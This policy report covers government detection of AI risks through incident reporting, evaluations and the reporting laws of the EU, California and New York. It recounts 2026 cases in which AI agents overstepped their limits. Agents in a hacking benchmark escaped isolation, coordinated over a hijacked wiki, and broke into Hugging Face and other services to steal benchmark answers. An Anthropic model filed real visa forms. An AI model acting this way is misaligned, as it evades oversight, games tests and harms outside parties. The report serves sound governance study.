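# How governments can detect emerging AI risks through incident reports and standardised safety evaluations

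## Why public agencies learn of AI harms late

Incident reports and safety evaluations are the two main ways for a government to learn what advanced AI systems do and what harm they might cause. Governments need them because the companies that build and run the systems hold most of the relevant knowledge. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes information on how the systems perform after release as largely out of reach of policymakers and the public. A public agency tends to hear of a problem when a victim complains or a journalist writes about it, usually after the harm has happened.

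The systems at issue are mostly foundation models, general-purpose models that take a great deal of data and computing power to build and serve as the base for many different products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models at a given time. Its examples from March 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which newer models have since overtaken. Because such lists date quickly, laws usually identify frontier developers, the companies that train these models, by the computing power they use in training.

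A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system built by someone else, such as a bank that runs its customer service on a developer's model. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, with limited human supervision. The model chooses the actions, and the software around it lets it run code, send messages or move money. An agent can therefore cause harm before anyone reads its output, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually causes harm through the person who reads it.

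### What outsiders cannot see at each stage

A frontier model goes through four stages, which overlap in practice: training, internal use, release and everyday use. In training, the model learns from enormous quantities of text and other data, and the developer then rewards it for good answers and completed tasks. Only the developer knows what data went in and how the early versions behaved. Outsiders see only what the company chooses to publish. Bommasani and colleagues found that the industry has not settled on norms for what to disclose. They list data acquisition, security practices, testing before release and effects on users among the areas where the public lacks information.

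AI companies often use a model internally, for work such as coding or research, well before the public sees it, and some models never go on sale. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that frontier labs often run more advanced models internally than those they offer the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Customers and outside researchers cannot find faults at this stage because they do not have access to the model.

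Narayan gives the example of a break-in in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of agents, most of them copies of an unreleased internal research model, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block high-risk cyber activity for the test. The company intended the agents to stay isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face, as another technology company, had a chance of noticing the break-in, but nobody outside OpenAI would have had anything to notice if the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own machines.

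The developer decides at release who may use the model and with what safeguards. Outsiders can then try the product, but they still cannot see the company's unpublished tests. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run a copy on their own machines, and much of what happens is then hidden even from the developer.

Everyday use scatters knowledge of a harm further. In the case of the bank, the developer's logs may hold the text that went in and out, the bank knows which accounts the assistant changed, and the customer knows that the rent went unpaid. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that signs of an incident can lie with partner companies, cloud providers and the firms that build products on a model, and that no single actor sees them all. They cite an analysis of incidents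 in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Engineers watch such live services closely, so monitors would presumably do worse with harms that are spread thinly over many users or appear only offline.

### Why tests before release miss failures

A developer's tests before release can miss harms because a tester generally has to think of a failure before testing for it. According to Sidhu and colleagues, these tests cover anticipated failures in controlled settings, while real use brings attacks, purposes nobody planned for and behaviour that had not appeared before. A deployer may connect the model to a payment system that the developer's testers never saw, and attackers continue their work after testing ends.

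Tests also miss some failures simply because they are rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of a million, and the developer tests it on 10,000 ordinary conversations. The chance that the test shows no failure is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000, or about 99%. If the public then has ten million conversations a day with the model, the failure occurs ten times a day on average. Testers can improve their chances by looking for the conditions that trigger a failure, but then they again need some idea of what they are looking for.

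Stanford HAI's brief argues that the most serious risks of advanced AI often emerge only after release. It compares this with social media, where governments did not require platforms to monitor or report harms systematically, and policymakers saw little until a mental health crisis forced them to react. The comparison is reasonable for everyday use, but it fits the July break-in poorly because that harm came from a safety test before release.

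*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), covers agents that break their operator's limits during development, evaluation or use. It advises companies to design their security on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weak spots. A reporting system that started only at release would miss any breaches before that point.

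### Incident reports and evaluations

An incident report generally describes an event in which an AI system contributed to harm or, under broader definitions, nearly did, though legal definitions vary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set out the official sense of the term at a federal workshop in May 2026. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. The notification is one-way, typically from a company, and is made after the event within a set time. The Forum distinguishes it from information sharing, the continuing exchange of knowledge about weaknesses and threats, and from incident response, which means containing the damage. A good report can reveal a failure that nobody had thought to test for, along with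 circumstances such as what the system was connected to and which safeguard failed. But somebody has to notice the event and recognise AI's part in it. An agency also cannot tell from reports how common a failure is unless it knows how much people use the system.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent it from doing. An evaluator might set a model a series of hacking tasks and count the successes, or ask it for help with a weapon and count the refusals. This can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone has misused it, which no incident report can do. The evaluator can also give the same tasks to the next model and compare the results. The test doesn't show how often people will use the ability, or whether the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

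The break-in of July 2026 was both an evaluation and an incident. An agency could have learned how skilled the agents were from their score on the hacking tasks, but it would have needed an account of the event to learn that OpenAI's isolation of the agents had failed and how they got round it.

### The public bodies

The bodies that receive incident reports are separate from those that run safety tests, with the partial exception of the EU AI Office. This part of the European Commission supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Developers of models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk must report serious incidents to the office, which can also demand documents and evaluate models itself. National authorities receive the reports on most other high-risk AI systems.

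In California, frontier developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. New York has created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The law firm Jones Walker sees this as a real difference between the two states, given the department's reputation for aggressive enforcement on cybersecurity. DIGIT will register large developers and receive incident reports. It will also publish a yearly report on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the law, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Members of the public will also be able to report incidents, and a report must state whether the incident involved a model in internal use, the stage outsiders see least, according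 to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. How well the office can use these reports will depend on its staff, and its first full-time employee, the deputy director, arrived only in September 2026. A separate unit under the state's attorney general handles lawsuits against developers, and StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) describes its creation.

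The main American testing body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has been renamed twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The federal government has since adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence, which some experts call more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and federal documents use the term "SI agents" for AI agents.

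NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as the industry's main point of contact in the federal government. CAISSI is not a regulator, and its agreements with developers are voluntary. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its duties also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It can test a model without the developer's cooperation once the weights are public, as it did in 2026 with the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It needs the company's consent to test an unreleased American model.

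The UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government formerly called the AI Safety Institute, also relies on developers' cooperation to see models before release. NIST lists joint work by the British and American institutes, including a test of a model before its release.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, supplies common terms for AI incidents but has no power over developers. Its definition of an AI incident covers events that lead directly or indirectly to harm, and in 2025 it published a common reporting framework, which it intends as a global benchmark. Its AI Incidents Monitor gathers cases from reputable news media. The monitor is useful, but a government that relied on it would learn of an event only after journalists had reported it.

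### From incident databases to reporting laws

People outside government were the first to keep records of AI harms. One of the first collections was the AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from the public. Its founder, Sean McGregor, described it in a 2021 paper, where he counted as an incident any situation in which an AI system caused or nearly caused real-world harm. That same year, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and their effects. Official vocabulary developed more slowly, and in 2024 the OECD still called "AI incident" an "emerging term", as Sidhu and colleagues note.

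The first US federal attempt at compulsory disclosure was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies training the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a duty to report serious incidents. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broad AI safety bill, and asked three scholars to lead the study that became the California report. Bommasani and colleagues delivered it in June 2025. They took no side on any particular bill but recommended a system for reporting adverse events, arguing that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. California enacted its frontier AI law, SB 53, that September, and it has been in force since January 2026.

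New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, the final version is closer to California's law and gives the new office power to make rules.

The federal government has meanwhile kept to voluntary measures. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for plans to respond to AI incidents. Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented this call in *AI Incident Management* at NIST's May 2026 workshop, which had more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the workshop's report in November, still lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. An executive order of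 December 2025 also announced a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with federal AI policy.

New York and Illinois have gone ahead anyway. New York's DIGIT opened its register on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers must sign up by 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

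## What an agency needs to know

Information is useful to an agency if it could change a decision the agency hasn't yet made. If tests show before release that a model can break into computer networks, an agency can ask the developer to limit who can use it. After release, the same result mainly helps the people who defend those networks.

### Seven kinds of information

A capability is something a model can do when a tester tries to bring it out, and a tendency is something it does without instruction. An agent that can break into a server is dangerous if a criminal directs it. If it also tends to break into servers to finish ordinary tasks, it is dangerous whoever runs it.

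Safeguards block harmful uses of a model or confine it, such as a filter that refuses requests for malware. They fail when a user finds wording that gets past the filter, or when an agent finds a way out of its isolated test machine. Security breaches are break-ins at the developer. The worst case is the theft of a model's weights, because the thief can then run the model and remove its safeguards. An analysis of SB 53 for the California Assembly lists unauthorised access to the weights among the events that can count as a "critical safety incident", the state's term for what developers must report.

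Different organisations hold each kind of information, and some kinds arrive much earlier than others:

| Information | Who holds it first | How early it warns | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The developer, and any testing institute it lets in | Usually before release | Whether to seek a delayed or limited release, and whom to warn |
| Tendencies to act outside instructions | The developer, in its training and test logs | As early as training | Whether to press for stronger isolation before tests go on |
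| Safeguards and their failures | The developer, outside testers and attackers | Before harm, if a tester finds the gap first | Whether to press for a fix or for restricted access |
| Internal use | The developer alone | Before release | Whether to examine a model that nobody outside can buy |
| Scale and type of public use | Companies that host models or build applications on them | Before harm or alongside it | Which sectors to watch and where to send staff |
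| Harms | Victims, deployers, doctors, police and insurers | After the event | Whether to investigate, order a correction or change the rules |
| Security breaches | The developer or its cloud provider, if either notices | After a theft but often before misuse | Whether to call in law enforcement and prepare for misuse |

Leading indicators, such as test results on capabilities and tendencies, change before harm occurs. Lagging indicators, such as injuries and financial losses, record harm that has already happened. Some information is both, such as the theft of a model's weights, which is a loss the developer has already suffered and an early sign to the public of attacks to come. Usage figures alone are a poor measure of danger, but they help an agency guess where harm will occur.

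The earlier an indicator is, the less certain it tends to be. A model may score high on hacking tests and never hack anyone, so an agency that acted on every high score would hold back many harmless products. An agency that waited for proof of harm would make fewer such mistakes, but would act too late to protect the first victims. Lagging information can still protect others. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists preventing repeats, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance among the uses of such information.

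### From a test result to a break-in

In 2026, signs that agents might act on outside computer systems without permission appeared in public test scores and in one company's logs before they reached the news. In testimony that June, Meserole (2026) reported that Anthropic's AI model Mythos was the first to complete every task in CyBench, a benchmark that measures how well an agent finds and exploits security holes by itself. This result showed that the skill existed, which is a reason for an agency to tell hospitals and banks to fix their software quickly, but it did not show whether an agent would use the skill without instruction.

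OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in later showed that there were signs of that tendency inside the company by then. On 8 May, an agent in training was given a task that required internet access, which OpenAI had blocked. It tried to get round the block and failed. This probably counts as a near miss under the definition NIST, NSA and CISA adopted in October, which covers events that stop short of a control incident but carry a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Only OpenAI had a record of the attempt. On 13 May another agent, which did have internet access, used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a file. That was already an unauthorised action on an outside system, though a small one.

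By 26 May agents had found an unauthorised route to the internet, and an internal team saw some of this around that time. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, the company found that someone or something had gained administrator control of an internal software server, and it revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July.

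An agency that knew the facts of 5 July could have asked OpenAI to keep the tests off until somebody had checked the agents' isolation, but it would have had to act within days. California generally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Under that deadline, a report on the events of 5 July could have arrived as late as 20 July, a week after the break-in. A report on what the internal team saw in late May would have arrived by about 10 June, early enough to act on, but it would have looked far less alarming. OpenAI writes that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

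### Three proposals

In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments measure and monitor AI themselves. They define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as repeating the measurement to detect changes. Governments would test systems already on the market and track research through publications, benchmark scores and the computing power used for new models. Whittlestone and Clark cite a 2019 NIST study of more than a hundred facial recognition systems, which found that performance differed significantly between demographic groups. They wanted governments to repeat such audits continually because companies keep updating their products. They also thought that data on computing power could reveal early on which companies were likely to build highly capable systems.

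The proposal deliberately limits governments to examining what any customer could buy. They would not seek privileged access to company information, although Whittlestone and Clark allow for confidential exchanges about security threats. This limit makes the plan inexpensive and hard to object to. In 2026, however, an agency working within this limit would have learned the CyBench result but nothing about the agents in OpenAI's training runs. Since the proposal, the British and American testing institutes have built some of the capacity that Whittlestone and Clark asked for, and they go beyond the limit whenever a developer lets them test an unreleased model.

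In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers report different information to different recipients. Only governments would receive details of how a developer trains and deploys its models, including planned training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, reports of incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and descriptions of safeguards. Developers would receive information only if they contributed some. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. For instance, a method for making a model follow its instructions is both a safeguard and part of what the model can do.

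Lawmakers have adopted parts of this scheme. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework covering the security of unreleased weights, their response to critical incidents and the risks of internal use, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). California and the EU both require reports of some incidents. President Biden's order made developers in the United States report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but it has since been rescinded. The mandatory rules still don't cover near misses. Extending them to do so is the top recommendation of *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

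*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments link data on how AI is used after release with data on incidents and wider effects. The companies that host a model can see how much each sector uses it, and application makers can see what people use it for, but the effects often appear elsewhere. For example, if many employers screened CVs with the same few systems, usage data would reveal this, and an agency could then check whether those systems reject the same applicants everywhere.

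Stein and colleagues list data that governments could request and the drawbacks of each item. Data on usage by sector may show competitors where the gaps in the market are. Counts of declined requests and closed accounts help to measure misuse, but having to report them gives a company a reason to detect less of it. Chat logs require users' consent, and those who agree may not be typical. No large company has usage data for copies of public-weight models that run on private hardware.

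Governments have done more to adopt incident reporting than to link data. The EU's AI Act already required some monitoring after release when Stein and colleagues wrote. California requires incident reports to give the nature and date of an event, but Davis Wright Tremaine does not mention any accompanying usage figures. Even reporting is limited in many countries. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

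### The argument for compelled disclosure

The argument for making developers disclose more rests on three premises:

1. Serious risks show first inside companies.
2. Companies do not reliably disclose them.
3. An agency that knew of them could act.

OpenAI's logs held signs of danger two months before the July break-in, but logs help detect risks only if someone reads them. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI employees learned that their AI was behind malicious activity at RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after an AI safety group called the Nightingale Collective had found it. In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts in May and sent the site unusual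 files, apparently to look for weaknesses. OpenAI replied that its August report had covered the May event, and neither side found evidence that this probing was part of the July break-in.

A disclosure law that only requires companies to report the incidents they know about would miss the ones they haven't noticed, so it also needs to require them to look for incidents. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, includes such a requirement. Signatories have to monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases and give outsiders a clear way to report incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices.

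The companies' record on disclosure is mixed. Hugging Face made its break-in public on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected the suspicious activity on its own side. OpenAI then told the public within two days. Later that month it disclosed that the agents had reached four other services (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*). But it acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had published them, according to Claims Journal. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found none. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government when a model needed more than a set level of protection, and Google DeepMind aimed to share information about models that posed a serious unmitigated risk. Such promises have some value, but a company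 can change them when they become inconvenient.

Whether an agency can act depends on its powers and what it learns. In June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that Anthropic agreed to strengthen the filters on its Fable 5 model before making it available again worldwide. Both companies wanted to sell the models, which gave the government leverage it would not have over an internal test.

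Californian officials said the July break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with one another. An agency without the power to intervene can still use what it learns to write better rules. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends SB 53 largely as a way to produce evidence for later policy. This benefit is weaker than preventing a particular break-in, but easier to obtain.

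### Costs and the voluntary alternative

Kolt and colleagues note that some developers may lack the staff to document tests and incidents. They also raise a more serious worry, that a duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Fear of liability would discourage them further. An agency would then lose the leading indicators, which are the hardest for it to replace. A law can require the tests as well as the results, but a developer can still run a required test badly.

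Reports can also leak. An account of how agents escaped their isolation might help an attacker, and details of training methods would help a competitor. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the scheme that Kolt and colleagues propose would keep training details from competitors. Neither measure protects an agency with poor security from hackers. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from learning from the reports.

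Some information would go unused. Whittlestone and Clark warned that a government might set up a "measurement body" with no real connection to the officials who make decisions, and advised starting with small projects that meet a clear policy need. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) argues that broad definitions of an incident would bring in so many reports that officials would overlook the serious ones. The alarm of 27 June lends this objection some support. OpenAI's responders had the logs and traced the activity to the agents, but still let the test continue.

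The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) considers voluntary exchange better suited to near misses and other early signs. Its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 member companies agreed to share information about weaknesses in models, attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. This probably lets engineers discuss details that their lawyers would keep out of a report to a regulator. The FMF warns that companies would share less if taking part triggered a legal duty to report.

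The FMF says the exchange led to concrete security improvements at member companies in its first year, but its May 2026 brief gives no examples. At that point, members shared information only with each other, and the FMF was still exploring how to include governments. Hugging Face, the company that the agents broke into, is not a member, so a warning sent only to members in June would not have reached it. The members also have an interest in a narrow law, because they would have to file the reports under a broader one.

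GovAI and the FMF therefore disagree most sharply about near misses. The FMF reasonably argues that companies may stop discussing them freely once each one could become a regulatory matter. But the early warnings at OpenAI were mostly near misses that were minor when they happened, and a voluntary system lets the company decide whether anyone else hears of them.

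## What counts as a reportable incident

A company has to report an event only if it meets a condition set in a law or code, called a reporting trigger. With few exceptions, the main triggers in California and the EU require harm, usually serious harm. By contrast, under the voluntary guidance that three US federal agencies issued in October 2026, an AI agent that breaks its operator's limits can cause an incident even if nobody outside the company is affected. The choice between these approaches largely determines how early an agency hears of a failure.

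### The official definitions

The OECD's definition is the broadest of those that depend on harm. It defines an "AI incident" as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Harm includes injury to people's health, damage to property, communities or the environment, and disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes violations of human rights and breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. The definition sets no minimum severity, so a minor injury is enough.

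The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) separates incidents, which have led to harm, from "AI hazards", which could plausibly lead to harm but have not. The OECD incidents monitor's entry *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) classifies that restriction as a hazard because nobody had reported any harm. An AI system writes the monitor's explanations, which do not represent the OECD's official view.

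The EU's AI Act uses much the same list of harms to define a "serious incident", but requires most of them to be more severe. It covers death, serious harm to a person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's draft guidance limits these breaches to large-scale, significant interference with those rights, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The Act's definition does not include near misses.

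The Commission reads "serious incident" more broadly for the most capable general-purpose models. Its guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines aren't binding (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). Its reporting template for these models also lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

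California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four kinds of event:

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law's threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage.
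- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has suffered harm. Learning that a model's weights have been stolen could give an agency time to prepare for attacks, but the theft becomes a critical safety incident only once somebody is hurt. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of New York's law tied safety incidents to even larger harms, such as death or serious injury to at least 100 people.

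The federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA defines a control incident as one or more AI agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator set, whether to define the task or to keep humans in charge. The limits may be implicit, and the actions can happen in development, evaluation or use. They don't have to involve computer security. For example, an agent that makes a payment or moves machinery without permission could cause a control incident. A near miss carries a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident without becoming one.

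The definitions also differ on whether they separate attacks on an AI system from cases where the system oversteps by itself. The OECD and the EU don't separate them, since their definitions depend only on whether an AI system led to harm. California has separate clauses for stolen weights and for models that escape control. The federal agencies' definition covers control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, and leaves out cybersecurity attacks, in which a computer system is the target. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed.

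A single event can include both instructed and uninstructed actions. An April 2026 entry in the AI Incident Database describes Anthropic's test of an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic told the model to get round the network restrictions of its test environment and contact a researcher. The model did this, but it also posted details of its escape on several public websites. The escape would not count as a control incident because it was instructed, but the posting probably would.

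### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, on its released model GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never intended to release. Each task required an agent to exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a hidden answer. Some tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

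Once the agents had escaped their isolation, they looked for the answers online. On 9 July one of them took control of a customer's application on Modal, an AI cloud platform. The agents also inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the benchmark, and over the following days they broke into its systems. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data, as well as credentials for the company's internal messaging platform. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset.

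Most of the agents already had the correct answers by then. They continued because they had read online that the benchmark also checks how an agent finds its answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores. A few agents declined to take part, and some noted in their reasoning that the activity was unauthorised but carried on. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also broke further into OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a group of research machines.

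Hugging Face was the most affected outside organisation. It had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and advise its users to replace theirs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, though the company was still checking whether the agents had reached customer or partner data. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents also reached four other services, using exposed credentials to enter one account at each. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

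Hugging Face, the victim, discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. Its monitoring, which uses AI to detect suspicious activity, flagged the intrusion, and the company reported it to law enforcement. When Hugging Face told the public on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent had carried out the attack but not whose model the agent used. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later. OpenAI needed another day to connect the activity to Hugging Face, which it notified on 21 July. It published its full account in August, alongside an independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

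Between 16 and 19 July, neither company could have filed a complete report, because Hugging Face did not know the source of the attack and OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked anyone. OpenAI later found that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the company had not been using it on these tests.

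### Why California's law did not cover it

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) gives the likely reasons why California's officials placed the break-in below SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars, which leaves only the clause on deception as a possible ground for requiring a report.

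Arnold and Llerena find each part of that clause uncertain. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which may amount to deceiving the developer. But they may just have used every means available, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide their actions. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the benchmark to measure hacking in a closed environment and did not expect an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is that the event must demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk. The break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries, so it was far less severe than the disasters the law describes.

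OpenAI's August account makes it easier to argue that the last condition was met. The company wrote that its models' capabilities now "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents" and that other models would soon have similar abilities. A strict regulator might have seen this as evidence of increased risk. But a reporting duty that depends on such an argument is weak, because the company makes the first judgement and has an interest in the answer.

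Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the duty to report applies only if it is already established that agents deceived their developer and how dangerous they are. An agency needs a report to find out both. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53 and the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, now calls settling for the narrower law a mistake. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout by an AI agent has yet clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois share.

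### Why the EU's law probably did

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are less sure that the break-in was reportable. They point out that it did not kill or injure anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure, and arguably did no serious harm to property.

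The case for a duty to report is stronger if a cybersecurity breach is enough to make an incident reportable. The Commission takes this view in its guidelines, and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a separate deadline for reporting such breaches. On this reading, OpenAI had to report the break-in because its agents had entered another company's systems and taken data. If the agents had only escaped their test environment, OpenAI's controls would have failed in the same way, but there would have been no outside breach to report.

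A similar event might also escape the reporting duty if it involved only an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the Act's duty applies once a model is on the market. The research model chiefly responsible for the break-in was never on the market, though it could have done much of the same damage alone. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, and its part in the break-in makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the Act did not apply.

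Euractiv notes that the EU's AI Act does not make entirely clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it, and OpenAI's other filings illustrate the problem. Its agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and left about 18,000 posts there, using the site to pass messages to one another. Nobody has shown that this caused measurable harm, but OpenAI filed an incident report. It filed no formal report on its agents' activity at the software repository RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

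The Commission's AI Office may now have to settle some of this. It judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the matter the first test of how the EU enforces its AI rules.

### Three other cases

Between May and August 2026, an Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Anthropic had asked it to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live government website and used that instead (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

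Hoefer thinks this looks much like a control incident, and he is probably right. Nobody told the model to use the live site, and its task was limited to the practice copy. The main doubt is whether 20 unprocessed forms are "significant", a word the agencies do not define. The applications seem to have caused no harm of the kind the OECD, the EU or California require. But they revealed a fault that could be serious elsewhere, for instance if an agent practising bank transfers switched to real accounts when the practice system failed.

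Small harms to many people cause the opposite problem. If a chatbot gives two million people slightly wrong tax advice and each loses $100, the total loss is $200 million. Yet no single user has much reason to complain, and the chatbot has not broken any limit that its operator set. The OECD's definition can cover this case because it includes indirect harm and a series of events. California's threshold is five times the total loss. Under the EU's definition, it is unclear whether many small losses add up to serious harm to property. The same question arises for harm to health, because the EU's reporting template covers both mental and physical harm but requires the harm to be serious.

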